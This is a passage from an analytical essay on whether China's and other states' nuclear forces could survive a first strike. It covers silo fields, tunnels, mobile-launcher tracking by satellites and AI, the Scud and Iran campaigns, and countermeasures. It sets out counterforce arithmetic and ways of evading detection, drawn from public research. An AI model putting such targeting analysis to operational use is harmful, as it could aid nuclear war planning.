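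A shortage of nuclear material probably won't prevent it, though. In 2023, China had enough highly enriched uranium and plutonium for roughly 1,000 warheads. Zhang (2026) estimates in *China’s Uranium Enrichment Expansion* that China's capacity to enrich uranium will have doubled between 2020 and the end of 2026. He thinks that only part of the increase is for nuclear power and that some of the rest is probably for weapons.

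### The older tunnels

Before it dug silos on this scale, China relied mainly on tunnels. Crews can keep a mobile launcher inside a mountain, where satellites cannot see it, and drive it out to fire. The Pentagon has estimated that China has thousands of underground facilities and builds more each year, according to *How is China Modernizing its Nuclear Forces?* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

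Kristensen and colleagues think that with launchers in tunnels across such a large area of mountains, even a major nuclear power could not stop China from retaliating with some of its missiles. That is a strong claim, because the tunnels are vulnerable at their entrances. An attacker could block the exits without crushing the tunnels, if it knew where all the exits were. American planners never solved this problem for missiles buried under a mesa.

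Tunnels also hide how many weapons a country has. In 2011 the former Pentagon official Phillip Karber suggested, largely from evidence about the tunnels, that China might have more than 3,000 warheads. Specialists at the time generally estimated fewer than 300. Arms Control Wonk's *Counting China’s bombs*, a collection of blog posts on nuclear weapons, calls Karber's figure a myth. Such uncertainty could discourage a first strike, because the arsenal might be ten times larger than it looks, but it could also persuade a rival to build more weapons.

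### What Beijing has said

China at first said nothing publicly about the discovery of the silos. State media then dismissed them as windmills, and officials later denied that China was significantly expanding its nuclear forces (Tong Zhao, *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, 2024). In a November 2025 white paper, the government repeated that China keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum its security requires and would never use them first.

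In July 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV came closer to an admission, airing a documentary in which a military engineer, Cui Daohu, said that his unit had built positions for missiles and called them the country's "strategic trump cards". He said that each finished position allowed China to deploy more strategic weapons and have them ready sooner, and that the positions could withstand an attack and support a counterattack. The Russian state outlet RT (2026), relaying the *South China Morning Post*, reported this as a rare acknowledgement of the new silos. But Cui did not name the missile, and RT noted that his description fits the DF-5, so he may have been talking about the mountain silos rather than the desert fields.

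### The attacker's bill

China has not published what the silo fields cost, so outsiders cannot calculate a cost-exchange ratio in money, but they can calculate one in warheads.

The United States deploys roughly 1,800 nuclear warheads. If it aimed two at each of the 320 desert silos, it would use 640, or 36 per cent of them. It would also have to hold many in reserve to deter Russia. If it reserved half, the attack would use 71 per cent of the other 900.

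The table assumes that each warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the silo it targets, close to the Belfer Center's figure for a modern submarine-launched warhead, and that the outcomes are independent.

| Warheads per silo | Warheads used | Silos surviving, on average | Chance that none survives | Share of 900 warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 32 | Almost nil | 36% |
| 2 | 640 | 3 | 4% | 71% |
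| 3 | 960 | 0.3 | 73% | 107% |

Three warheads per silo would probably destroy every silo, but the attacker does not have enough warheads for that. Even two per silo would leave only 260 for all other targets. Two for each of the 48 DF-5 silos would take another 96. The remaining 164 would have to cover the mobile launchers' garrisons, the places the launchers might drive to, the submarine base, the airfields and the command posts. Some of the original 1,800 are also useless for a surprise attack because they are bombs and cruise missiles that aircraft would take hours to deliver.

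The silos also improve on the MX shelters because a DF-31 carries one warhead, where an MX carried ten. An attacker therefore uses two warheads to destroy one, even if it knows that every silo is full. If only 100 of the silos are full and the attacker cannot tell which, it uses 640 warheads to destroy about 99, or more than six for each. Against the MX shelters, the Soviet Union would have used about 2.7 for each warhead it destroyed.

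The United States could respond fairly cheaply by putting some of its many stored warheads back on missiles it already has. Once those missiles are full, it would need new missiles or submarines. Tyler Bown, whose argument Asia Times summarises, thinks Washington should give less weight to damage limitation and accept that each country can devastate the other, rather than answer the silos with a large increase in warheads. This is close to Acton's position, and the silos make it more persuasive.

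### How many missiles would survive

Even if an attack on China's missiles would take a lot of resources, the missiles might not survive it. In 2020 the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang built a model to estimate how much of China's nuclear force would survive an American first strike. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*, written after Israel's 2025 campaign against Iranian missile launchers, applies the model to China's current force and to a hypothetical force in 2035.

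The silo calculation takes the accuracy of American submarine-launched warheads and the strength of Chinese silos from earlier studies. It assumes that concealment doesn't protect the silos, since private researchers found the fields in commercial satellite images. On these assumptions, China should expect none of its present silo missiles to survive. For 2035, the simulation assumes that half the missiles have their warheads attached in peacetime. Even if China filled every silo and attached every warhead, at most two or three missiles would survive.

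That low figure agrees with the table above. China could try to build stronger silos. By Washburn's formula, they would have to be about five times as strong to cut a warhead's chance of destroying one from 90 per cent to 50. If two warheads were then fired at each of the 320 silos, 80 would survive. Nobody has shown that China can do this, and it would be odd to try now that the silos are already built.

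The model uses more steps for mobile launchers. In peacetime they sit in garrisons whose positions the United States knows, and very few survive an attack. In a crisis they leave for underground sites closer to where they would fire, and American sensors have several chances to detect them. The detection probabilities come from Wu's study. The 2035 calculation assumes every brigade now in service or in development has its full number of launchers.

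The mobile force survives much better on high alert, but CSIS does not find the result reassuring. If American surveillance keeps improving and Chinese planners make cautious assumptions about how many of their warheads will work, at most 22 launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads would survive an attack in the 2030s.

Thirty warheads of 425 kilotons each, the yield CSIS uses, could destroy a great part of urban America. But Chinese planners have to consider how many would get through, because advocates of better American missile defences think a future system should be able to intercept an attack of that size. If interceptors stopped four in five, six warheads would land. McNamara would not have called that assured destruction, although it is hard to imagine a president who would accept it over almost any dispute with China.

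The silo figure is more reliable than the figure for mobile launchers. It depends on accuracy and blast, which are well understood, though a shared error in the attacker's aim could spare many silos, as Bunn and Tsipis argued in 1983. The launcher figure depends on the chance of detecting a truck, which nobody outside a few intelligence agencies knows, and on China continuing to keep its launchers in garrison until a crisis. If a launcher's true chance of escaping were twice the value used in the model, twice as many would survive. The Rocket Force could also get much of that improvement by sending more trucks out in peacetime, which requires fuel, crews and, above all, leaders willing to let warheads out of storage. CSIS blames China's exposure mainly on China's own choices about what to build and does not think that all nuclear forces have become vulnerable.

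A 2024 RAND report by Dahlia Anne Goldfeld and colleagues concludes instead that the United States can no longer rely on disarming China and must assume that China could absorb an attack and retaliate. RAND and CSIS disagree partly about what counts as success. CSIS considers thirty surviving warheads a poor result for such a buildup, while RAND asks whether the United States could count on none surviving. CSIS also calls damage limitation against China "a very difficult mission", because it would use too many warheads and conventional missiles cannot reach the silos.

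### What the silos are good for

If only two or three of the 320 silo missiles would survive an attack, the silos' most certain benefit is that they absorb warheads the attacker could otherwise aim at China's mobile launchers, whose missiles are the most likely to survive. CSIS grants that the silos make a pre-emptive attack harder but denies that they add much to China's ability to retaliate. But the first effect contributes to the second. With 640 fewer warheads to aim at the mobile launchers, an attacker can cover less of the ground where they may be hiding, so the silos should help the launchers survive.

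The silo fields are also too far away for American conventional cruise missiles to reach, so the United States would probably have to use hundreds of nuclear weapons to attack them. During a war over Taiwan, a president might be tempted to strike a few launchers with conventional weapons, but nobody could describe a nuclear attack on the silo fields as a limited operation.

The benefit from empty silos is less certain. There is no public evidence that China moves its missiles between silos, as the American shelter plan would have done. If it doesn't, an enemy that sees a missile being loaded knows where it is from then on. The Pentagon's statement that more than 100 silos are loaded suggests that American intelligence has been watching the loading, though the Pentagon could have estimated the total from missile production. If the United States knows which silos are full, it would need 200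 warheads instead of 640 to attack 100 missiles. An attacker may still not trust its information, because it can leave the other 220 silos alone only if it is confident that China has not filled any of them since it last got a good look.

Silos may matter most if China adopts launch on warning, since a solid-fuel missile with its warhead attached can launch within minutes of an order. The small number of missiles that would survive an attack would then matter much less. China is building early-warning satellites and practising such launches. But it would have to attach the warheads in advance, and for decades it has kept them separate from the missiles. Until that changes, silo missiles caught in a surprise attack would be unarmed.

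### Three explanations of the buildup

The dispute over China's motives affects what we can learn from the silos about countermeasures. They are evidence of how a threatened state responds if China built them to protect its ability to retaliate, but much weaker evidence if it built them for prestige or to coerce its neighbours.

Zhang argues that China built the silos to protect its nuclear force. In his account, China has always sized that force against whichever country its leaders considered the main enemy. From 1969 that was the Soviet Union. Once China could strike back at Soviet cities, it stopped building up its force and producing nuclear material, even though it could hardly retaliate against the United States, which by then was almost an ally. After 2011 its leaders came to see the United States as the main adversary. They judged that a small force would not reliably survive American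 counterforce and missile defences, and they decided the scale of the new force during Xi's military reforms of 2015–16. Zhang expects the arsenal's eventual size to depend heavily on the defences and counterforce weapons that the United States builds.

Zhao thinks the silos owe more to politics than to military calculation. American capabilities improved gradually and fairly openly, and China did not rush to build when Reagan announced his missile defence programme in 1983, or when George W. Bush left the treaty limiting such defences in 2002. Many Chinese nuclear specialists did not expect the silos and privately say they still do not understand the military reason for them. Building large numbers of silos is also an expensive way to beat missile defence, and China could instead have added better decoys, manoeuvring warheads or unusual flight paths, as Russia did. Zhao also asks why, if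 American weapons were the main reason, Beijing did not say so and blame Washington.

According to Zhao, Xi expected relations with the United States to worsen and believed that a larger arsenal would make Washington accept China's rise and leave its political system alone. Xi also freed the military from limits that earlier leaders had set, while the civilian experts who used to argue for a small force lost influence. In his view, the resulting policy fits China's security needs less closely than the old one did.

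Zhang has a good answer on 1983 and a fair one on 2002, since the United States was not yet the enemy that China was arming against. But choosing the main enemy is a political judgement, so his answer partly supports Zhao's argument. Zhao accepts that large numbers of silos may be particularly helpful against a disarming strike. His point about decoys is a strong argument against missile defence as a motive, but it has little bearing on the fear of losing the missiles on the ground. The silence is harder for Zhang to explain, though China has been secretive about its nuclear forces under every leader, whatever its reasons.

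A speech Xi gave in December 2012 fits both the security and the status accounts. The Japan Times (2024) quotes an internal summary, verified by *The New York Times*, in which Xi told the missile force's generals to prepare for military intervention by "a powerful enemy" and called their force a pillar of China's status as a great power. He apparently valued the force for both reasons, so it may be a mistake to insist on only one.

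American officials give a third explanation, that China wants to match the United States and use its weapons for coercion. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) collects their statements. Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote that the United States could soon face two nuclear peers. Two of his senior arms control officials, Thomas DiNanno and Christopher Yeaw, described a Chinese arsenal close to America's and a buildup "toward parity".

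Whether the numbers support them depends on which warheads are counted. Even 1,500 Chinese warheads in 2035, a projection that the Pentagon has left out of its last three reports, would be less than half the total American stockpile. But the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, has projected rough equality in deployed warheads by the mid-2030s, and 1,500 would not be far below the 1,800 that the United States deploys today. Equality in deployed warheads would not prove that China intends to coerce anyone. The simulation also casts doubt on that intention, because most of China's intercontinental missiles would be destroyed before they could be fired, and a government seeking superiority would presumably want to fix that first.

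A force built for protection could also be useful for coercion. If Chinese leaders no longer fear a disarming strike, they may feel freer to pressure Taiwan, and American leaders may be slower to intervene. *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (Zhao 2026) describes how badly the two governments misread each other. Chinese analysts see American talk of damage limitation as preparation for fighting and winning a nuclear war. American strategists see China expanding its nuclear force without explanation and expect it to make nuclear threats if it starts losing a conventional war. Each side describes its own weapons as a response to the other's. Zhao thinks neither government tests its worst assumptions often enough, though he does not claim that both sides' fears are equally accurate.

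On the evidence so far, protection against a first strike was probably one of the main purposes of the silos, and Xi's political aims probably explain much of why China built so many so quickly. Kristensen and colleagues also list several motives without singling one out: surviving a first strike, getting past missile defences, balancing the missile force between silos and trucks, keeping up with Russia and India, and national prestige.

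### Whether AI played any part

Neither Zhao nor Zhang presents AI as a reason for the silos. Zhao discusses military pressures on China from accurate warheads, missile defences, conventional missiles near its coast and better surveillance from space. Zhang stresses counterforce and missile defence.

The timing also suggests that fear of AI did not drive the buildup. If Zhang is right, Chinese leaders settled its scale in 2015 or 2016, several years before the first large language models, and construction began in 2020. American defence officials were talking publicly about autonomous systems and machine learning by 2015, so a Chinese planner could have worried about what these technologies would do to mobile launchers. Nobody can rule this out, because the deliberations are secret, but the other threats Chinese leaders could see at the time are enough to explain the decision.

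The silos therefore cannot show that cheap countermeasures would defeat a much more capable AI-assisted attacker. However, China, which has a large and growing technology sector, did choose to build silos when facing a stronger opponent. AI might have helped with the construction. Cui told CCTV that unnamed "new technologies" had sped up the work. If AI was among them, this was industrial use, not delegation.

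Better software would also gain an attacker little against the desert fields. The attacker already knows where the silos are and can expect to destroy 99 in 100 with two warheads each. A program that analysed satellite pictures perfectly could help by showing which silos were full, but only until China fills them all. After that, the attacker is limited by its number of warheads, and if it needs another 300 it has to build them or take them out of storage. The mobile launchers and tunnels lack this protection because they depend on concealment, which can fail suddenly when someone builds a better sensor. In the simulation, they account for nearly all of China's surviving warheads.

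Authority to fire has stayed with people throughout. In a report to a Non-Proliferation Treaty conference in April 2026, China described a highly centralised command in which the Central Military Commission, the party body headed by Xi, raises the alert level and orders any counterstrike. Analysts describe six stages, from everyday readiness to a formal launch order. At the fourth, designated base commanders receive authority to launch, but only once formal orders arrive from the commission. The purges suggest that China's leaders are reluctant to trust even their own generals with warheads. Kristensen and colleagues add that a larger force could make Chinese leaders less anxious about losing it and so less likely to overreact. That would also weaken the motive for automation that Horowitz and colleagues describe.

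## Mobile launchers: satellite tracking and the hunts in Iraq and Iran

Nearly all the Chinese warheads that survive in the CSIS simulation are on trucks, which have little protection except concealment. Russia and North Korea also rely heavily on mobile launchers. If AI makes any part of a nuclear force much easier to destroy, it should be the mobile launchers.

### How quickly a sighting goes stale

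A launcher can drive away after a satellite detects it and before a warhead arrives. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), Li Bin of Tsinghua University in Beijing calculated how much this helps. He assumed that the warhead came from a submarine 4,000 kilometres away and took 14 minutes to arrive. In that time a DF-31 launcher moving at 20 km/h could travel nearly five kilometres. A 100-kiloton warhead destroys a truck within about 2.9 kilometres, so at China's average road density two warheads would cover every road the launcher could have reached. If the launcher moved at 40 km/h, it would take eight warheads.

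An attacker could do that. Li concluded that the United States could destroy all 20 of the launchers he expected China to deploy if it knew where each one was when the attack began. The table applies his formula to older sightings.

| Age of the last sighting when the attacker fires | Warheads per launcher at 20 km/h | Warheads per launcher at 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 2 | 8 |
| 30 minutes | 20 | 80 |
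| 1 hour | 57 | 226 |

A very dense road network would double these figures, while bends and dead ends would reduce them. An attacker that had lost sight of 20 of the faster launchers for an hour would need about 4,500 warheads, two and a half times as many as the United States deploys.

The attacker also needs a fresh sighting of every launcher at the same moment. A research proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* explains that this is hard because some launchers will probably be hiding when leaders decide whether to attack. The attacker must therefore have followed the whole force for days or weeks, at night and through cloud, continually estimating where each launcher might be. Detecting a launcher narrows the estimate, as does watching a road and seeing no launcher on it. The estimate widens again between observations.

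Satellites follow predictable orbits, so a launcher crew can wait for a gap in coverage, then drive and hide again before the next satellite arrives. A gap of tens of minutes is long enough to move tens of kilometres. The attacker then loses track of the launcher for as long as it stays hidden.

None of this helps a launcher that is still in its garrison. Tracking matters only once the launchers go on alert, as Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*

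### What AI adds to the search

The most obvious job for AI is searching satellite images. No team of analysts could examine every road in China several times an hour, but software might. *AI and ISR*, a forum post on machine intelligence-gathering, describes programs that continuously search radar images, sound recordings and radio emissions and match unusual signals across them, which used to take analysts weeks.

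Matching detections from different sensors helps because each sensor has different weaknesses. A radar satellite can detect a large metal object at night, and an optical satellite can identify it the next morning. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence Space Assets SAR Electro Optical and AI Fusion* makes this point mainly about ships, and argues that anyone trying to hide must now defeat several kinds of sensor at once.

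AI could also reduce the area the attacker has to bombard. A heavy launcher cannot use every road, and software with data on the bridges, the slopes and the crew's past habits could rule out many of them. If it ruled out nine-tenths, the attacker would need 23 warheads instead of the 226 in the table.

A program can find a mobile launcher in satellite images only if a satellite has photographed it. Predictions based on a crew's habits work only if the crew moves in regular patterns, and a commander can avoid those by choosing routes at random, for example by rolling dice.

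### The case that mobile missiles are exposed

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that technology is making nuclear weapons harder to hide and protect. Their Belfer Center brief lists what has changed since the United States hunted Iraqi missiles in 1991: better radar satellites, drones, autonomous ground sensors, receivers for many more kinds of signal, and faster ways to get the results to commanders. They accept that finding mobile missiles is still a major challenge and that strong states can protect their forces, but they expect weaker states with small arsenals to struggle.

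The historical evidence comes from *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2014). In 1985 the Soviet Union deployed the SS-25, an intercontinental missile carried on a truck. That July the Reagan administration ordered an urgent programme to attack such missiles. According to a declassified history by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the programme had to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the force.

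Radio gave the Americans their best chance of finding an SS-25 launcher. Each launcher travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, at least one guard vehicle and a truck with supplies and a field kitchen, and their crews had to talk to each other and to headquarters. Satellites could trace a transmission only to an area several kilometres across, but a decoded message could give a much more precise location. If a crew reported reaching a numbered site that analysts had already located, the Americans knew where to aim.

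Long and Green add that since 1991 the United States has built stealthy drones that can watch an area for hours, and a system that locates callers by combining intercepts from the ground, aircraft and satellites. The United States also has ground sensors small enough to pass for rocks, and tracking tags that an agent might hide on a vehicle.

How well the Cold War programme worked is still secret. Censors removed the two pages about it from the NSA history. Long and Green infer a good deal from the money spent and from scattered reports, including one by a Russian officer who relied on the Western press. They take no position on whether an American first strike would have succeeded at any particular time. Even the official goal was modest for a disarming strike, since destroying 75 of every 100 launchers would leave 25.

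Crews could stay off the radio, but Long and Green argue that telephone lines tie launchers to particular places and couriers are slow. A government that expects to lose contact with its crews may also feel it has to authorize them in advance to fire. Governments have been reluctant to spread the decision among more officers in this way, even without giving any of it to a machine. Long and Green found no evidence that Pakistan had done so, despite the pressure it is under.

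China may have partly solved the problem of radio transmissions revealing where mobile launchers are. If the concrete pads near the Hami silos are for mobile launchers, crews there could communicate over the fibre-optic cable that connects the pads to the command centres, without transmitting at all. But satellites have already photographed the pads, so their locations are known.

### Fifty radar satellites

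Uninterrupted tracking from space depends on radar because, unlike cameras, it works at night and through cloud. One radar mode detects moving vehicles by the slight change in the echo's frequency when they move towards or away from the satellite. This mode loses a truck that stops or drives across the beam. Another mode makes detailed pictures of stationary objects.

In the late 1990s the United States planned Discoverer II, a system of 24 such satellites at about $100 million each. Congress ended it in 2000, doubting the cost and the schedule. Li analysed a proposed successor with 21 satellites and found that three-storey buildings beside a road would give a satellite less than a one-in-four chance of detecting a launcher, and trees on both sides would give it almost none. The radar also briefly loses a launcher whenever the launcher turns a corner, and at a busy junction it might then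 pick up the wrong vehicle.

A flat-sided cover over the launcher would help more by reflecting the radar beam away from the satellite. Reducing the launcher's radar signature from 10 square metres to 2 would raise the number of satellites the attacker needs from 21 to 50. At 0.2 square metres the attacker would need 200, and at the theoretical limit of 0.01 it would need 2,139.

*Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, modelled the contest in much more detail. He designed several sets of satellites and ran repeated simulations under randomly varied conditions to see whether each set would detect the launchers. He used a second model to track the attacker's uncertainty about where the launchers were. He then placed warheads side by side to cover the areas of uncertainty, and simulated attacks on two opponents, one comparable to the United States and one weaker.

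Tracking would require 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, and the system would cost a few hundred billion dollars. MacDonald also found several countermeasures that were cheap or already available. He concluded that current and future radar satellites were unlikely to do much to undermine mobile missiles.

In a later talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) said that other scholars had implicitly assumed that crews would operate their launchers badly. He argued that simple changes in how crews operate would protect the missiles today, and that technical countermeasures could protect them into the near future. The Stanton Foundation proposal likewise argues that Lieber and Press underrated the gaps between satellites and so overrated what a small number of them could do.

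Long and Green criticised an earlier study by Li for considering only space radar and leaving out drones, ground sensors and intercepted communications. The criticism is fair, and it also applies to MacDonald's thesis, though his later talk considered several remote sensors working together. His results are strong evidence that radar satellites alone will not find a well-run mobile force, but weaker evidence that an attacker combining them with other sources would also fail.

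### Satellites have become cheaper

MacDonald's price of a few hundred billion dollars for 50 to 100 satellites, or several billion each, now looks high. In 2026 SpaceX won a $4.16 billion American award for low-orbit radar satellites that will track aircraft (*The Engineering Calculus Behind SB-AMTI*, 2026). The award is between 1 and 2 per cent of MacDonald's total.

The comparison is very rough, because the award may not pay for a complete system and aircraft are easier to track than trucks. A satellite moves about 30 times as fast as a radar aircraft, which blurs the echo from the ground and hides slow vehicles. Following a truck moving at 20 km/h might require a much larger antenna and more power. But the American defence budget could easily cover a system that cost $20 billion or $30 billion, and AI might reduce the cost of satellites further. A state with mobile missiles should therefore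 not assume that its enemy cannot afford the satellites.

A satellite in a much higher orbit could also close the gaps, since it stays above the same region. China has one, 35,800 kilometres up, that tracked a Japanese-flagged oil tanker about 340 metres long. Chen, in *3 satellites track all Chinese radar images confirm US military fears*, reports that three could watch ships around the world continuously. But the satellite's resolution is about 20 metres, according to Small Wars Journal (2025), and a DF-31 launcher is 18 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, so the launcher would be hard to tell from any other large vehicle.

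The United States now has to protect mobile launchers of its own. Its Army and Marines are putting launchers for conventional missiles in the Pacific, where Chinese satellites can observe them. In *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, Wermeling (2026) argues that interfering with Chinese surveillance may be crucial to the launchers' survival.

### Which countermeasures would still work

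*Timed movement* costs almost nothing, but it is the first countermeasure that more satellites would weaken, because it depends on gaps in coverage that a large enough constellation would close. Crews could still avoid cameras by moving in bad weather, but radar works through clouds.

*Netting* over a road hides a launcher much as Li's trees do, but it has to contain material that blocks radar, since ordinary fabric does not. Extra satellites might catch the launcher through an open side, but better image recognition cannot find a launcher that is not in the image.

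An attacker can see the netting, though, and aim at it. On Li's figures, nine warheads would destroy everything under 50 kilometres of netting, whether it hid one launcher or ten. Netting is therefore more useful for escaping tracking than for hiding a launcher permanently. A launcher that enters a covered junction with four covered exits could be on any of four roads, and after three such junctions it could be on any of 64.

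*Tunnels* offer the same concealment and much better protection from blast. More satellites would make it harder for launchers to enter or leave a tunnel unseen. CSIS notes that the United States has shown it can block access to deeply buried sites with conventional weapons. A launcher that stays in a tunnel the enemy knows about may therefore survive but be unable to fire.

*Decoys* are the countermeasure most exposed to better software. A decoy has to look right to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and it also has to behave like a real launcher. A dummy that never refuels, or travels without a guard vehicle, may fool someone looking at a single picture but not a program that has tracked it for a month. The designers of the MX dummy faced the same difficulty. It may be easier to make the real launchers look like decoys or ordinary lorries.

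*Jamming* a radar satellite takes only a fairly weak transmitter. The radar pulse weakens on its way to the ground and the echo weakens again on its way back, while the jammer's signal makes the trip only once, so it can drown out the echo from a truck. More satellites, observing from more directions and on more frequencies, would force the defender to use more jammers. The enemy could also infer from a jammer that something nearby is worth hiding, so the defender would need to jam a wide area or run jammers in many empty ones. The defender could also attack the satellites or their ground stations, but in a crisis that might start the war it was trying to prevent.

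The Stanton Foundation proposal adds that only radar can watch wide areas at night and through cloud. If jamming or decoys defeat radar, the other sensors can't replace it, however good the software that combines their data.

Most of these methods therefore still work against a much larger number of satellites, though all are less reliable than they were in 2021. A mobile force that relies on timing alone is vulnerable. One that combines netting, tunnels, varied decoys and jammers, and sends some launchers out in peacetime, should be able to keep at least part of itself hidden from space without letting a machine make decisions about firing.

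### AI on the side that hides

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI can aid deception as well as detection, and that it may make war more uncertain. A defender can use the same methods that detect patterns to avoid creating them. Software could plan irregular routes for a hundred launchers and several hundred decoys, generate believable radio traffic for convoys that don't exist, or design markings that cause image classifiers to make mistakes.

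The seeker has the harder task in one respect, because it must be right about every launcher and even a few mistakes can be enough to protect the defender. But a state that is far behind in AI may not know which tricks still work, because it can't test them on the enemy's software. Geist's argument therefore applies best to rivals of similar AI ability. A weaker state would do better to rely on countermeasures that deny the enemy information altogether, such as tunnels, than on ones meant to fool software it has never seen.

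Deception of this kind could involve a great deal of AI, but people would still decide whether to fire.

### The Scud hunt of 1991

For a long time, the main real-world evidence on hunting mobile launchers came from Iraq. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired about 88 modified Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, according to the Atlantic Council's *Missile Defense NATO Russia*. The United States flew about 1,500 sorties against the launchers but could not confirm that it had destroyed any mobile ones. Some unconfirmed strikes may have succeeded, but Iraq kept firing missiles.

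Long and Green think analysts have read far too much into this failure. The coalition had barely prepared, and when the bombing began it had not identified the Iraqis' surveyed launch sites or hiding places. Iraqi crews used telephone lines and couriers, so there was little radio traffic to intercept. A Scud weighs less than half as much as an SS-25, which makes it easier to move and hide. Coalition aircraft carried conventional bombs, which have to land close to the target, whereas a nuclear warhead can destroy a truck from two kilometres away. Because the Scuds were inaccurate and carried conventional warheads, the coalition was unwilling to risk many pilots to stop them. An official American survey noted that the coalition's patrols were arguably "less than aggressive".

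These are good reasons to expect a better-prepared hunt to do better. But the point about communications partly weakens Long and Green's case. Iraq kept its launchers hidden for weeks by using telephones and messengers, which any nuclear power can afford. Long and Green doubt that a nuclear power would accept such slow communications, but one that only wanted to retaliate, and didn't mind taking a day or two to do so, might readily accept them.

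### Israel's campaign against Iranian launchers in 2025

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran in Operation Rising Lion. Iran's first two waves of retaliation contained 150 ballistic missiles, and later waves contained only tens. Israel says it destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force, and prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. These figures come from one of the combatants, but the shrinking waves suggest the campaign had an effect.

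CSIS thinks Israel's campaign is a better guide than the Scud hunt to how a state would attack nuclear forces, because Israel had far more at stake than the coalition did in 1991. It credits years of intelligence work, infiltration of the Iranian military, attack drones smuggled into Iran in advance, and precise strikes. Agents could locate bases and storage sites before the war and learn how the crews worked. The smuggled drones could strike at the start without crossing Iranian air defences. Control of the air then allowed aircraft and drones, unlike satellites, to wait over an area until a launcher appeared.

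CSIS does not mention AI. Israel may well have used it to sort images or choose targets, but no published figures show how many of the 120 launchers to credit to agents, drones, aircraft or software. The campaign does not demonstrate what AI analysis can do to a mobile force, since most of the methods CSIS describes would have worked without it.

If Israel's figure is right, about 240 launchers survived. Destroying a third of the launchers and making the others fire less often was a considerable success for a country worried about conventional missiles, but the same result would have been catastrophic if each surviving launcher had carried one nuclear warhead.

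Israel also had nearly two weeks to hunt Iran's launchers. A launcher gives away its position when it fires, and in a conventional war the attacker can then find it and stop it from reloading. A nuclear launcher may need to fire only once, so the attacker has to destroy it before it fires.

### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, this time in a much longer campaign. Iran had between 2,500 and 6,000 ballistic missiles before the war, Reuters reported (Sullivan 2026, *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*). About a month into the war, American sources told Reuters that a third of Iran's arsenal was gone and another third was probably damaged, destroyed or buried. These figures are for missiles, not launchers, so they can't be compared directly with Israel's 2025 claim.

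The word "buried" may matter a good deal, because bombing a tunnel entrance does not destroy the missile inside, and a crew with bulldozers can eventually dig it out. American engineers planned something similar when they considered putting the MX under a mesa. A government can't use a buried missile in the first week of a war, but if the government survives, it can still use the missile to retaliate later.

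Nobody seems to have known how many missiles Iran had left. In June President Trump said that 22 per cent of the arsenal remained, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Hits Iran Radar Sites; Trump Says Missile Arsenal Down to 22%* (2026), or 21 per cent, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Only 21% of Iran's missile capacity left, Donald Trump says*. He also said he knew the number of missiles and drones almost exactly. Twenty-two per cent of the Reuters range would be between 550 and 1,320 missiles.

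By November American intelligence estimated that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, at least half of its pre-war stock. Ben Ari (2026), on the Israeli news site ynet, took the estimate from *The Wall Street Journal* and quoted an Israeli official who warned that Tehran was rearming. New production and recovered missiles may account for some of the difference from the June figure, but the rest suggests that the June figure was too low.

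This uncertainty is as serious a problem for a disarming strike as the surviving weapons. After months of war, the attackers' estimates could still be wrong by hundreds of missiles. A president considering a nuclear first strike would have to be sure of the result in advance and would not have months to correct mistakes.

### Smuggled drones against Russian bombers

Ukraine used smuggled drones against Russia, a nuclear power, in June 2025. In an operation called Spider Web, which took 18 months to plan, Ukraine's security service hid small attack drones in cargo trucks and launched them near Russian air bases. The drones hit about 40 aircraft, including Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers that Russia will struggle to replace. Experts cited by CSIS think Ukraine may have damaged or destroyed up to 70 per cent of Russia's working strategic bombers.

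The bombers were standing in the open at known airfields, so Ukraine did not have to search for them. The attack is therefore weak evidence about tracking launchers on the road, but it is a clear warning about launchers in garrison, which are also easy to damage and in known places. Russia had not provided enough hangars, guards and netting, which would have stopped many of the drones for much less than the price of a bomber.

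### China and Russia are harder targets

Control of the air would be the hardest part of the Iranian campaigns for an attacker to repeat. CSIS says the United States could not be sure of it in a war with China, and without it aircraft and drones can't circle over a launcher's patrol area. Long and Green suggested in 2014 that a stealthy drone might reach western China from Afghanistan through northern Pakistan, but that route has been harder to use since American forces left Afghanistan in 2021. China is also about six times the size of Iran, and Russia about ten times.

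Agents and smuggled drones are easier to use against other countries, because they don't depend on air superiority. Ukraine has shown that Russia is vulnerable to them. But an attack on a nuclear force would have to reach every garrison at almost the same moment, and also deal with submarines and silos. An operation that big would take several years and involve many people, any of whom might be caught, and the attacker could not be certain that the target had not found out.

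The attacker would have one advantage over Israel: it could use nuclear weapons. It would not need to see a launcher at the moment of impact if its warheads could cover all the roads nearby. A crude sighting is therefore more useful against China than it was against Iran, which is why reducing the search area matters so much. But if the launchers have already scattered, the table at the start of this section applies, and after an hour's delay the attacker would need hundreds of warheads for each launcher.

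A surprise attack on launchers still in garrison is therefore a greater threat to China and Russia than an Iranian-style hunt for launchers that have left. The cheapest improvement for both countries is to keep more launchers moving in peacetime. Li recommends that China move its missiles without warheads and send the warheads separately, in smaller vehicles, when they are needed.

Li worried that an American claim to be able to track every launcher could do harm even if it was false. As long as Chinese leaders think they can hide their missiles by moving them from time to time, they can leave the warheads in storage. If they came to believe that satellites could follow every launcher, they might send the launchers out with warheads already on the missiles.

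## Missile submarines: quieter boats and protected waters

Missile submarines have more room to hide than missile trucks, which are limited to roads, but the United States still followed many Soviet missile submarines on patrol from the 1960s to the 1980s. The Soviet Union took more than twenty years to solve this problem. This episode is the best record of how quickly a nuclear power adapts once a rival can find its weapons.

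### Listening for Soviet submarines

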